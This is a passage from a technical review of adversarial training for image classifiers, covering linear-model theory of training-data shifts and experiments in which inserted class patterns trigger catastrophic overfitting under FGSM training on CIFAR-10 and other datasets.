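An attacker with a per-feature budget of $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ = 0.02 can change each weak feature's mean from +0.01 to −0.01. Even if the attacker leaves the strong feature alone, the mean of the weighted sum becomes

$$1 + d\,\eta(\eta - \varepsilon) = 1 - d\eta^2 = -2$$

This is three standard deviations below zero, so robust accuracy is at most 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 99.87% clean accuracy and 99.8% robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues call the first classifier natural and the second robust.

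An attacker can shift each feature against its weight by the full budget. The best linear classifier under attack can therefore be found by subtracting the training budget from the size of each feature's mean. Each feature's best weight is proportional to the remainder, or zero if nothing remains. On the original data, the strong feature keeps 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, while the weak features have means smaller than the budget and get zero weight. Adversarial training therefore produces the robust classifier if it finds the best linear one.

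Now suppose someone shifts every feature of every training example by 0.02 before training begins. The same subtraction gives:

| Training data | Budget in training | Strong mean, before → after | Weak mean, before → after | Robust accuracy on original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1 → 0.98 | 0.01 → 0 | 99.8% |
| Shifted away from the label | 0.02 | 0.98 → 0.96 | −0.01 → 0 | 99.8% |
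| Shifted towards the label | 0.02 | 1.02 → 1 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.03 | 1.02 → 0.99 | 0.03 → 0 | 99.8% |

Shifting features away from the label is the more harmful manipulation for ordinary training. The weak features then point to the wrong label, so an ordinary linear classifier learns negative weights for them and gets about 99.9% of clean test examples wrong. Adversarial training is immune because the reversed means are smaller than the budget. Tao and colleagues' Theorem 1 states this for any shift $\varepsilon$ from $\eta/2$ up to, but not including, 1/2. If the shift were smaller than $\eta/2$, the weak features would keep more than $\varepsilon$ of their original mean, and the adversary could not cancel them. At 1/2 or above, adversarial training would lose the strong feature too.

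A shift towards the label, which Tao and colleagues call a hypocritical perturbation, makes the training data easier to classify. It adds exactly as much to each mean as the attacker then subtracts. This leaves the original means, 1 and $\eta$, so adversarial training produces the natural classifier, as Theorem 2 states. The training protects only the part of the feature that the manipulator added.

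The remedy is to train with a budget large enough to cancel both parts. By Theorem 3, the smallest budget that gives the robust classifier is $\varepsilon + \eta$, and any smaller budget leaves every weak feature in use. Robust accuracy still rises gradually as the budget approaches $\varepsilon + \eta$. In the example, it is 12% with a training budget of 0.025 and 73% with 0.0275. A classifier can therefore depend on all 30,000 weak features and still resist most attacks if it gives them small enough weights.

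Theorem 4 covers data and classifiers of any kind. If the manipulation $p$ moved an example by at most $\varepsilon$, then undoing it costs an attacker at most $\varepsilon$, and attacking the original example costs at most another $\varepsilon$. An attack on the manipulated data with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ can therefore reach everything that an attack on the original data can reach with $\varepsilon$:

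$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le 2\varepsilon} L\big(f(x + p + \delta), y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta), y\big)$$

A low worst-case loss at $2\varepsilon$ on the manipulated training set thus guarantees an equally low one at $\varepsilon$ on the original training set. The theorem doesn't show that a network can reach such a low loss, or that the result carries over to new images. Larger budgets can also reduce clean accuracy. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues doubled the budget of PGD training on ordinary CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 80.9% to 68.0%. In Tao and colleagues' image experiments, budgets of about 1.5 to 1.75 times $\varepsilon$ worked best.

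The shift towards the label is an inserted feature: a fixed pattern that depends on the label, with strength $\beta$ equal to $\varepsilon$. Unlike a cosine pattern, it runs along features that already predict the label, and it is missing from the test data. The failure also differs from catastrophic overfitting. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the true worst case, so replacing it with PGD would change nothing. On the manipulated data, the natural classifier is robust to any attack within the training budget, and the failure appears only on unmanipulated data. The model is therefore more informative about how inserted features can harm multi-step training than about sudden collapse.

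### From the best classifier to the course of training

These results describe which classifiers can be robust, or which one is best, but not how training reaches them, so they cannot predict that a network will become robust and then lose its robustness within an epoch. The immediate cause of the collapse also cannot occur in the linear models, because their loss never curves in a way that makes FGSM choose the wrong perturbation. A model does not need to be deep to collapse, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed a collapse in a toy network with a single convolutional layer.

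Several recent papers analyze the training process in the linear setting. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use a similar Gaussian model with strong and weak features to study datasets in which some classes are rare. They prove that if the training budget lies between the weak mean and the strong mean, the weights on strong features never fall during training and the weights on weak features never rise. This condition no longer holds after Tao and colleagues' shift towards the label, which raises the weak mean from 0.01 to 0.03, above the budget of 0.02. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proves a related threshold for a different synthetic dataset, where adversarial training gives one type of feature a positive weight below a certain budget and zero weight above it.

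Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives the whole learning curve for linear and logistic regression on Gaussian data with Euclidean attacks. As the number of input dimensions grows, the random course of training approaches a curve given by a system of differential equations. For adversarial least squares with a single class of data, Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best solution, although one does in ordinary least squares without noise, so adversarial training is less stable even in a very simple case. But Sabelli solves the attacker's problem exactly at every step, so no stronger attack exists and catastrophic overfitting cannot occur.

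Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, come closer to the situation in which networks collapse. They analyse a two-layer convolutional network trained against a one-step attack. Their images are made of patches, a few containing a strong, robust feature of the class and many containing a weak, non-robust one, all with added noise. Each simulated image has one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1, and the attack budget is 1.2.

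Early in training, how fast the network learns a feature depends on the cubes of the patch strengths. The weak patches contribute 15 × 1³ = 15 and the strong patch only 2³ = 8, so the network starts with the weak feature. In ordinary training, learning stops there because the loss is soon close to zero. In adversarial training, the attack grows stronger as the network relies more on the weak feature, until the attack erases the weak patches completely and the network stops learning from them. The strong patch keeps at least 0.8 of its strength under any permitted attack, so the network keeps learning from it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 epochs and then began to rise. Li and Li prove that, with high probability, this kind of adversarial training ends with a robust network.

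This is the reverse of catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness comes first and reliance on easy features follows. Two of the assumptions may explain the difference. First, all features are perpendicular to one another, so they don't interact, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspect that interaction between features causes the curvature that breaks FGSM. Second, the attack's step is proportional to the gradient up to a limit, so the attack is very weak at the start of training, when the network is almost flat, whereas FGSM uses the full budget from the first batch. Li and Li list deeper networks and multi-step attacks as future work. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of theory to explain why a robust teacher network can fail to produce a robust student, and reports that other researchers have since used it to explain why memorising training examples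 hurts robustness on new ones.

Theories of the collapse itself are less complete. *ZeroGrad* (2021) argues that FGSM training can produce a huge weight update when the network nears a local minimum, which would explain why the collapse is sudden and often comes late. More detailed measurements suggest that the collapse is more gradual. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every few dozen batches. Robustness disappeared over about 75 batches, after the FGSM direction had been drifting away from the PGD direction for 200 to 300 batches.

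Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan infers that nothing in training pushes the network back once it starts to drift. The loss barely changes along this path only because FGSM no longer measures the worst case. This could not happen in the Gaussian model, where the training loss includes the true worst case and would rise sharply as robustness disappeared.

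According to one of Pan's three informal propositions about the dynamics, the squared size of the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the squared size of its running average shrinks like $1/T$. This is wrong if the drift is a random walk, because the squared size of the average then also grows in proportion to $T$. A simpler explanation for the average's robustness is that it lags behind, since it mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so batches. The propositions also take the flat direction as given, so they do not predict when, or on which data, a network will start to move along it.

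## Inducing catastrophic overfitting by varying the strength of an inserted feature

The linear model predicts trouble when an inserted pattern is strong enough to classify clean images but too weak to withstand an attack. In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tested this by training deep networks on many copies of CIFAR-10 that differed only in the strength of the pattern. They later expanded this workshop paper to full length, adding larger images and a larger network.

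### The sweep

The main experiment used PreActResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that is common in research on fast adversarial training. Each network trained for 30 epochs on FGSM examples generated without a random start. The researchers trained three networks, each with a different random seed, for every combination of perturbation budget (2, 4, 6 or 8/255) and feature strength (from 0 to about 25/255).

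They then attacked each network using PGD with 50 steps of 2/255, within the same perturbation budget it was trained with. They ran the attack ten times on each image from different random starts and counted the image as robust only if all ten attempts failed. The test images carried the same class patterns as the training images, so a network could score well by using the patterns alone.

A feature strength of 0 gives ordinary CIFAR-10. On these images, FGSM training stayed robust at budgets of 2, 4 and 6/255 but collapsed at 8/255. The budgets of 4/255 and 6/255 turned out to be the most informative, because the ordinary images cause no collapse there but some patterned ones do. Three feature strengths at a budget of 6/255 show the range of outcomes:

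| Feature strength β | Pattern's contribution after the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | −4 levels | as on ordinary CIFAR-10 | as on ordinary CIFAR-10 |
| 8/255 | 2 levels | near 100% | 0% |
| 20/255 | 14 levels | near 100% | near 100% |

When the pattern is much weaker than the budget, the network does not use it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's overlap with the photographs, which makes a faint pattern hard to detect. Another reason is that the attack can reverse a pattern this weak. With a strength of 2/255 and a budget of 6/255, an attacker can turn a contribution of +2 levels into −4, so a network that relied on the pattern would misclassify its training examples.

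When the pattern is much stronger than the budget, it is a robust feature, and the network can classify images using it alone. The network has high robust accuracy only when the pattern is present and does very badly on ordinary photographs without it, so it has learned to robustly recognise the ten patterns rather than objects such as dogs and ships.

When the strength is close to the budget, training collapses. At a strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the network gained robustness for about ten epochs and then lost all of it. One would not expect this from the information in the images alone, because the pattern adds a perfectly reliable clue and removes nothing from the photographs, which were enough to train a moderately robust network without it. Clean accuracy does not signal the collapse, just as with ordinary images.

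Each setting had only three runs, but all three runs with the pattern collapsed, since their average robust accuracy was zero, while none of the three runs on ordinary images did. If three of these six runs were going to collapse regardless of the pattern, the chance that they would be the three with the pattern is 1 in 20. The same split occurred at both 4/255 and 6/255, which would happen by chance 1 in 400 times.

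The exact edges of the zone are less certain because collapse can vary a lot from run to run. One of the training methods that Pan tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 collapsed in half of its runs, and just adding measurements during training changed which seeds failed. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, and the same calculation for three runs gives 63%. A feature strength at which all three networks stayed robust may therefore still be unsafe.

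The position of the zone fits the linear model reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, the collapse appears when the strength is slightly larger than the budget, which is consistent with the threshold of ε + γ. The model does not predict the lower edge of the zone, which depends on when the pattern becomes useful enough for the network to start relying on it.

### Why budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 are less informative

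At a budget of 2/255, no feature strength caused a collapse. Robust accuracy was somewhat lower than clean accuracy but followed the same trend. Both were flat while the network did not use the pattern and rose once the pattern was strong enough to use.

This result shows that an easily learned non-robust feature is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting. The budget must also be large enough for FGSM to fail. A pattern with a strength near 2/255 is also easy to learn and too weak to be robust by itself, yet training succeeds. The loss is probably close to linear within such a small budget, so a single step still finds nearly the worst perturbation.

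At 8/255, training collapsed at most feature strengths, including zero. These runs therefore cannot show whether the pattern caused a collapse or whether it would have happened anyway. Most researchers have nonetheless studied the collapse at this budget.

### Other datasets, patterns and attacks

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the sweep in several other settings. Each time, they looked for a budget that was safe on the unmodified images and then added patterns of increasing strength. In the settings below, the pattern lowered the budget at which training collapses:

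| Images and type of attack | Unmodified images collapse at | Patterned images collapse at | Feature strength at the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 and 6/255 | close to the budget or slightly above |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel | 6/255 | 5/255 | slightly below the budget |
| SVHN, per-pixel | 6/255 | 4/255 | close to the budget |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | about 2 | 1.5 | close to the budget |

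CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so the researchers used the 100 cosine patterns with the lowest frequencies. Here the collapse came when the pattern was still slightly weaker than the budget, so an attacker could cancel it completely. This is possibly because CIFAR-100 photographs are harder to classify. A pattern that the attacker can only just cancel may then lower the loss more than learning from the photographs does.

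SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the researchers trained networks on it for 15 epochs rather than 30. The drop in robust accuracy seems to have been less complete than on CIFAR-10, since the lowest mark on the graph for SVHN is 20%, while those for the per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 go down to 0%.

For the Euclidean attack, the researchers replaced FGSM with a version that follows the gradient rather than its sign. The pattern caused a collapse at a budget of 1.5 but not at 1, at least for the feature strengths they tried. Similarly, with per-pixel attacks it caused a collapse at 4/255 but not at 2/255. They note that 1.5 is considerably larger than the Euclidean budgets most studies use.

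In the Euclidean runs, unlike the others, robust accuracy stayed at roughly 20% or less at every feature strength, even though the strongest patterns had a length of about 3, twice the budget. Judging by the linear model, the sweep probably stopped before the patterns became strong enough. For example, the earlier photograph with the bright window contributes −15 levels to the crude dog detector's average, which in Euclidean units has a size of 15/255 × √3,072, or about 3.3. To be robust by itself on this photograph, the pattern would need a strength of at least 1.5 + 3.3 = 4.8.

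The random patterns, tested at a budget of 6/255, also caused the collapse when their strength was close to the budget.

In the full-length paper, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced the collapse on larger images, using TinyImageNet (200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs) at a budget of 6/255. They got the same result with WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with about three times as many weights as PreActResNet18. The larger network's extra capacity did not enable it to learn both the pattern and the photographs without losing robustness.

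### A collapse that PGD did not detect

The last dataset was ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255. Using AutoAttack, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the networks' robustness had collapsed. The networks had appeared to keep some robustness under PGD because gradient masking hid the collapse even from this multi-step attack.

On CIFAR-10, PGD usually exposes the collapse if it takes enough steps. In Pan's runs on ordinary CIFAR-10, a collapsed network scored 86% under three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Pan also describes a collapsed run that kept a high score under ten-step PGD on the validation images but had lost its robustness on the test images.

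Even PGD with 50 steps may fail to reveal catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods on unmodified images. One of them, ELLE, encourages the loss to be locally linear. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy averaged 47.2% under PGD with 50 steps but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this AutoAttack average and standard deviation. By the same calculation, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under PGD, so someone who relied on PGD would have judged the network mediocre rather than collapsed.

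In the CIFAR-10 sweep, the zeros near β = ε are reliable because each successful attack is an actual adversarial example, but the high values elsewhere are upper limits. Those high values are easier to trust for very weak and very strong patterns, because weak patterns leave training much as it was on ordinary images, and the linear model explains why a strong pattern should be robust. Close to the edges of the zone, some networks that seem robust could have masked gradients, which would mean the true zone is wider than the measured one.

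### Training methods that prevent the collapse

PGD training shows that the patterned images can still be classified robustly when β is near ε. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the same network on the same images, with a feature strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, but used ten PGD steps of 2/255 instead of one FGSM step. The network stayed robust throughout. Ordinary gradient-based training can therefore find a robust solution, so the collapse requires both the pattern and the one-step attack.

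Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tried two methods that keep the one-step attack but try to stop it from failing. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, turns their measure of gradient alignment into a penalty that training has to keep low:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the FGSM perturbation, $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget, $L(x)$ is short for the loss at $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

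N-FGSM, which six of the same eight researchers helped develop, instead changes the starting point by adding random noise to the image before computing the gradient. Wong and colleagues' method also adds noise, but N-FGSM's noise can be larger than the attack budget. The main setting in N-FGSM is the width of this noise.

Both methods prevented the collapse on the patterned images, but at some feature strengths they needed a larger $\lambda$ or wider noise. A setting that works on one dataset can therefore fail when a pattern only a few brightness levels high is added to the same photographs, even with the same labels and budget. A $\lambda$ chosen on a standard benchmark may likewise fail on someone's own images, which could contain an easy feature of roughly the wrong size without anyone knowing.

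The noise in N-FGSM most plausibly helps by keeping the loss surface smooth enough for a single step. It does not seem to hide the pattern. Suppose the noise changes every pixel value by up to 12 levels, twice the budget of 6/255. Its standard deviation is about 7 levels per pixel value, but the crude classifier averages over 3,072 pixel values, which reduces the noise to about 0.13 levels. A pattern that contributes 8 levels is therefore as easy to detect as before.

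The methods differ greatly in cost. On ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan and Yao trained each of them for 100 epochs with the same network and the same averaging of weights:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| PGD | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

The figure for FGSM is above zero because Pan and Yao kept the best checkpoint of each run, which for FGSM comes before the collapse. GradAlign is slow because its penalty depends on gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating those gradients again. N-FGSM gets almost the same robustness with about a third of the compute.

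No value of $\lambda$ or the noise width is known to prevent catastrophic overfitting in every setting, even on unmodified images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with GradAlign at a budget of 16/255. All three runs collapsed, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 33.1% at the best checkpoint to 0% at the end. A larger $\lambda$ might have prevented this. Raising the budget and inserting a pattern may thus have the same practical effect of making a previously sufficient penalty too weak.

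### Replications and newer networks

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the sweep over feature strength and budget. The group that designed the experiment also ran all the repetitions on other datasets. These repetitions make it unlikely that the result depends on a detail of CIFAR-10, but unlike an outside replication, they cannot rule out an effect of the group's own code or training schedule.

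The closest later work is by Zhao and colleagues, who compared catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a small trigger in the image. They also inserted class-specific patterns into CIFAR-10, with strengths of 4, 6 and 8/255. Normally trained networks learned the patterns and scored between 10% and 18% on unmarked images, while adversarially trained networks scored 86–87%. They compared only clean accuracy, which would not reveal a collapse in robustness, and did not vary the attack budget relative to the strength of the pattern.

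PreActResNet18 and WideResNet-28-10 are convolutional networks, so the result may not carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. They measured how well the loss keeps its shape under perturbation, where 1 means almost no distortion. The measure stayed close to 1 for the transformer but fell to around 0.7 for some residual networks, which agrees with earlier findings that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

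Those images carried no inserted patterns. Residual networks trained at 4/255 also show no catastrophic overfitting on ordinary CIFAR-10, but inserting a pattern of about the same strength is enough to cause it. A transformer's stability on ordinary images therefore does not show that it would remain stable with such a pattern inserted.

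## What the network learns when an inserted feature breaks its training

To find out what a network with 0% robust accuracy has learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked training at a feature strength of 8/255 and an attack budget of 6/255. They trained PreActResNet18 on the same marked images in three ways: on unperturbed images, on ten-step PGD examples and on FGSM examples. The FGSM run collapsed near epoch 8 according to the full-length paper, or near epoch 10 according to the workshop paper.

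### From two sources of information to one

During training, they tested each network on the inserted set, the original set (no patterns) and the shuffled set (mismatched patterns). Accuracy without an attack was as follows:

| Training | Inserted | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | near 100% | about 10% | near 0% |
| PGD | highest of the three | above 10% | above 10%, but below original |
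| FGSM, before the collapse | similar to PGD | similar to PGD | similar to PGD |
| FGSM, after the collapse | near 100% | drops | drops |

The network trained on unperturbed images used only the pattern. It could have learned to recognise the photographs too, but the pattern alone brings the loss close to zero, after which training changes the weights very little.

PGD leaves only 2 of the pattern's 8 levels, which the photograph can easily outweigh. The PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. It did better with the correct pattern than with none, and worse with a misleading one, but it still recognised many photographs with no pattern or the wrong one. These results are averages over the test set, so they do not show whether the network combined the pattern and the photograph on each image or used the pattern for some images and the photograph for others.

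FGSM training at first gave the same results as PGD training. After the collapse, the network behaved like the one trained on unperturbed images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that it had lost what it learned from the photographs and relied only on the patterns.

The drop in accuracy shows only that the inserted pattern now determines the answer, not that the network has forgotten anything. The network may still recognise the dog in a shuffled image but give the ship pattern more weight. Testing whether it still holds information about the photograph requires examining its internal representations.

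### Curvature rises under both attacks

FGSM works only if the loss is nearly linear within the budget, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked how strongly it curved. Their measure is

$$\bar{\lambda}_{\max} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} \lambda_{\max}\Big(\nabla^2_{x} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_n), y_n\big)\Big)$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_x L$ is a matrix that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel value changes. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature along the direction in which the loss bends upwards most. The researchers averaged $\lambda_{\max}$ over a fixed set of 100 training images. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, so they did not compute it in full. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which found the largest eigenvalue by comparing gradients at two points on either side of the image.

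Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD before the collapse. It levelled off soon afterwards under PGD, but under FGSM it shot up near epoch 8 and ended about 100 times higher. This is probably because PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can find the high-loss points that a curved surface creates, and training then lowers the loss there. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so training on its examples does little to limit curvature.

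A rough calculation shows why a factor of 100 in curvature matters. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ changes the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$ on top of the linear change that FGSM uses. At a budget of 6/255, an FGSM perturbation has a length of about 1.3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The curvature scale on the published graph runs from about 0.1 to 10. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the extra change is less than 0.1. With $\lambda$ = 10, it could be as large as 8.5, while a network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The real change will be smaller, because FGSM doesn't necessarily follow the most curved direction and the curvature varies over that distance, but a linear approximation is still clearly useless at the higher value.

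Curvature also depended on the strength of the pattern. At 2/255, where the network does not use the pattern, curvature rose and then stayed stable. At 20/255, where the pattern alone is enough to classify the images, it rose much less. Curvature exploded only at 8/255.

This record does not show that curvature caused the collapse, because curvature, robust accuracy and accuracy on FGSM examples all changed at about the same time. GradAlign and N-FGSM, the two methods that prevent the collapse, provide better evidence. At stronger settings, both lowered the curvature on the same marked images, and training stayed robust. Both methods also change training in other ways, but those changes differ between the two, so a side effect is less likely to explain the result.

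Measuring only once per epoch also makes it hard to tell which change came first. In Pan's more frequent measurements on unmodified CIFAR-10, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 when accuracy under PGD began to drop. So at least on those images, FGSM began to fail before robustness disappeared. Nobody has reported an equally detailed timeline for marked images.

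### The attack stops targeting the pattern

Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations visibly resembled the class patterns, with some traces of the photographs. A working attack would be expected to look like this, because if a network uses the dog pattern to recognise dogs, the attack should weaken that pattern or add part of another one.

After the collapse, FGSM's perturbations looked like noise. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues confirmed that the perturbations no longer aligned with the inserted patterns and that their content had moved from low to high frequencies, whereas the patterns are low-frequency. By then, the network depended almost entirely on the patterns, so FGSM was no longer perturbing the features the network relied on most. In the PGD-trained network, both FGSM and PGD perturbations still targeted the patterns late in training.

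PGD does not seem to fool the collapsed network by erasing the pattern it relies on. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that PGD perturbations fooled the network on essentially every image but did not point along the patterns. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 also cannot fully erase a pattern of strength 8/255. A crude classifier that averaged over the pattern would still be right under attack whenever the photograph's own light and dark areas happened to agree with the pattern, so its robust accuracy would be higher than the collapsed network's 0%.

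Reliance on a non-robust feature therefore does not fully explain the vulnerability. The distorted loss surface also seems to create weaknesses, which are more like blind spots in one set of weights than a feature that an attacker reverses. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' account explains why FGSM stops finding these weaknesses, but offers less explanation of why they exist for every image.

They call the perturbations after the collapse "meaningless". Zhao and colleagues partly disagree, based on experiments with unmodified CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255. They found that perturbations for different classes were easy to separate at epoch 5 of FGSM training, but overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. But they argue that the later perturbations still contained a faint class-specific signal, which the network could use to infer the label from the attack itself.

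To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from that average. For FGSM with a random start, accuracy under ten-step PGD at the end of training was 34.0% with the penalty and 0.0% without it. This result is compatible with a hidden signal, but the penalty may have stabilised training for another reason. The published formula is also puzzling. It compares the signs of gradients, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so the penalty as written would pass no gradient back to the weights.

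A hidden signal is less necessary on marked images because the inserted pattern already identifies the class. The network can therefore classify FGSM examples of these images almost perfectly without using the perturbation.

### What remains inside the network

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether the network had lost information about the photographs or merely stopped using it. They fed unmarked CIFAR-10 images through each network, recorded the outputs of the penultimate layer (the last one before the final classification), and trained a separate logistic regression to predict the class from them. They call the regression's accuracy the feature accuracy. It can be high even if the network's own final layer uses only the pattern.

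Under PGD training, feature accuracy rose throughout and closely tracked the curvature. Under FGSM training, it rose at the same rate until the collapse and then declined. The network had therefore been learning about the photographs, and this layer then lost part of what it had learned. This rules out the explanation that the network kept recognising the photographs just as well and only gave the pattern more weight.

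However, "forgets" is too strong a word, because the axis for feature accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, and even the lower values are far above the 10% that guessing would give. Some of that accuracy may not come from training, since a linear classifier can do better than chance even on features from an untrained convolutional network, so the decline is more informative than the absolute level.

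The test also covers only one layer and detects only information that a weighted sum can extract. Lin, Yu and colleagues found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that a network's earlier layers distort sooner and more severely during a collapse, while later layers are relatively insensitive. The loss of information that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured near the output may therefore have begun much closer to the input. Repeating the test at every layer would show where the information about the photographs disappears.

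A similar loss seems to occur without inserted patterns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that after a collapse on ordinary data, the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. Wheels, which both cars and trucks have, would be an example.

### Removing the overlap

These measurements don't explain why the curvature rises. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the interaction between the patterns and the photographs was the cause, so they also trained networks on the projected images, which contain none of the photographs' own content along the class patterns.

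None of these runs collapsed. The network used only the photographs when the pattern was weaker than the budget, and only the pattern when the pattern was stronger. At a feature strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD. Feature accuracy also stayed low, because the network could fit the training data without learning about the photographs.

The two outcomes match the linear model. Without overlap, the model's threshold is β = ε, so the pattern is either enough by itself or no help in the worst case. With overlap, there is an intermediate range where the pattern helps on some images but the network needs the photograph for others. The projection removes this range, so the network no longer needs to combine the pattern with the photograph.

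### The proposed mechanism

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put these results together into three steps:

1. Adversarial training leads the network to combine an easy, non-robust feature with more complex, robust ones. Without pressure to be robust, it would learn only the easy feature.
2. To extract and combine both kinds of feature, the network becomes more non-linear, which raises the curvature of the loss.
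3. Under FGSM training, nothing limits this rise. Once the curvature is high enough, FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations, the pressure to be robust disappears, and the network returns to the easy feature alone.

The accuracy tests support the first step well. All three training methods used the same images and architecture, and the network relied only on the pattern whenever it faced no effective attack.

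The evidence for the second step is weaker. Here are the runs at a budget of 6/255, arranged by what the network had to learn:

| Feature strength and training | Learns from the photographs | Combines them with the pattern | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, FGSM | yes | no | rises, then stable |
| 8/255, PGD | yes | yes | rises, then stable |
| 8/255, FGSM | until the collapse | until the collapse | rises, then explodes |
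| 20/255, FGSM | very little | no | rises much less |
| 8/255 without overlap, FGSM or PGD | very little | no | low |

Curvature rose in every run where the network learned from the photographs, including the run where it ignored the pattern, and stayed comparatively low whenever the pattern was enough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the rise at 2/255 to the combination of features within the photographs. That may be right, but it is hard to test because nobody can list those features. A simpler reading is that recognising photographs robustly takes a more curved function than recognising ten fixed patterns, whether or not the network combines the two.

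The curvature also stays high after the collapse, even though the network has largely stopped using the photographs. If the curvature served only to combine features, it should fall. The third step gives a possible reason it doesn't. If the surface became flat again, FGSM would work again, the training loss would rise, and the weights would move away from the flat solution. High curvature may begin as a by-product of learning from the photographs and persist because it keeps FGSM from working.

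Pan found that, on unmodified images, the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged, still robust weights, which complicates the idea that the network finds a shortcut to a lower loss. This may differ on marked images, where the pattern allows near-perfect accuracy on FGSM examples once the attack fails. Measuring the training loss on marked images along the same path between weights would show whether the pattern gives the collapsed weights a lower loss.

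### Two changes in one control

The projection experiment is the main evidence for interaction, but it removes the overlap between the pattern and the photograph by deleting part of the photograph. Either the removal of the overlap or the deletion itself could have prevented the collapse.

The results at a budget of 8/255 suggest that deleting the photographs' content along ten of 3,072 directions was enough to prevent collapse. Unmodified CIFAR-10 collapses at this budget even though it has no inserted pattern. In the workshop paper's graph of this experiment, which covers budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, none of the runs collapsed. When the pattern was weaker than the budget, the network ignored it and learned from the photographs, much as it would on ordinary CIFAR-10, and the main difference was the deleted content.

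The projection removes only ten directions, but they have low frequencies, where photographs have much of their variation. They could include natural features that are easy to learn, such as a bright upper half in pictures of planes against the sky. If so, the ordinary collapse might also come from an interaction between easy and complex features, and the projection would have removed the easy ones. Alternatively, photographs with less variation in brightness may lead to a smoother loss surface. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

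This also weakens the conclusion at 4/255 and 6/255, where training on unmodified images does not collapse. Inserting a pattern lowers the budget at which training collapses, and deleting the low-frequency content seems to raise it. On the projected images, these two effects could have cancelled out. Interaction with the inserted pattern remains a good explanation for the collapse at these budgets, but the control does not isolate that interaction.

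Random patterns provide a partial check because using them involves no deletion. They overlap only slightly with photographs, but they also caused a collapse at a budget of 6/255. This does not necessarily contradict the interaction account, because the linear model predicts some failures even with so little overlap.

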